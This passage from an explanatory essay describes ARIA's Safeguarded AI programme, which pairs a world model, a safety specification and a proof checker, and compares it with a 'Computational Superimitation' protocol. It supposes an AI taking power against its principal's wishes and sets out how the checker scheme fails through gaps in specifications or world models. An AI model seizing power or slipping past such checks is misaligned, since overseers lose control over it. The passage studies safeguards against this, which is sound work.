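The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder, based its Safeguarded AI programme on these ideas, with Dalrymple as director. The programme combines a world model, a safety specification and a proof that an AI's behaviour satisfies the specification within the model. It targets particular applications, such as running an electricity grid, whose risks are easier to model than those of an AI with unlimited scope.

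### What has to go right

With Computational Superimitation, the AI must identify the right person, correctly infer what she would want in circumstances far outside her experience, and have beliefs close enough to hers that it won't take an irreversible gamble she would refuse. An AI that meets all three requirements gives her wish for control the same weight she does, so she needs no separate list of forbidden acts. But nothing else in the basic protocol prevents the AI from taking power against her wishes if it fails to meet one of them.

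An AI under Dalrymple's scheme can have the wrong goal and still be safe, but only if the world model allows for everything that could really happen, the requirements cover every kind of control that people want to keep, and the AI cannot act without the checker's approval. An omission from the requirements can be as harmful as an error in an inferred utility function, though people can read the requirements before the AI acts.

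An infra-Bayesian world model makes one of these conditions easier to meet, because the people who build it can leave questions open. But each open question can reduce the number of plans that pass. If the model leaves enough open for its builders to be certain it is correct, it might allow for a disaster under every plan, including doing nothing. The checker would then approve no plan, and the operators would have to run the grid themselves or accept a model that might be wrong.
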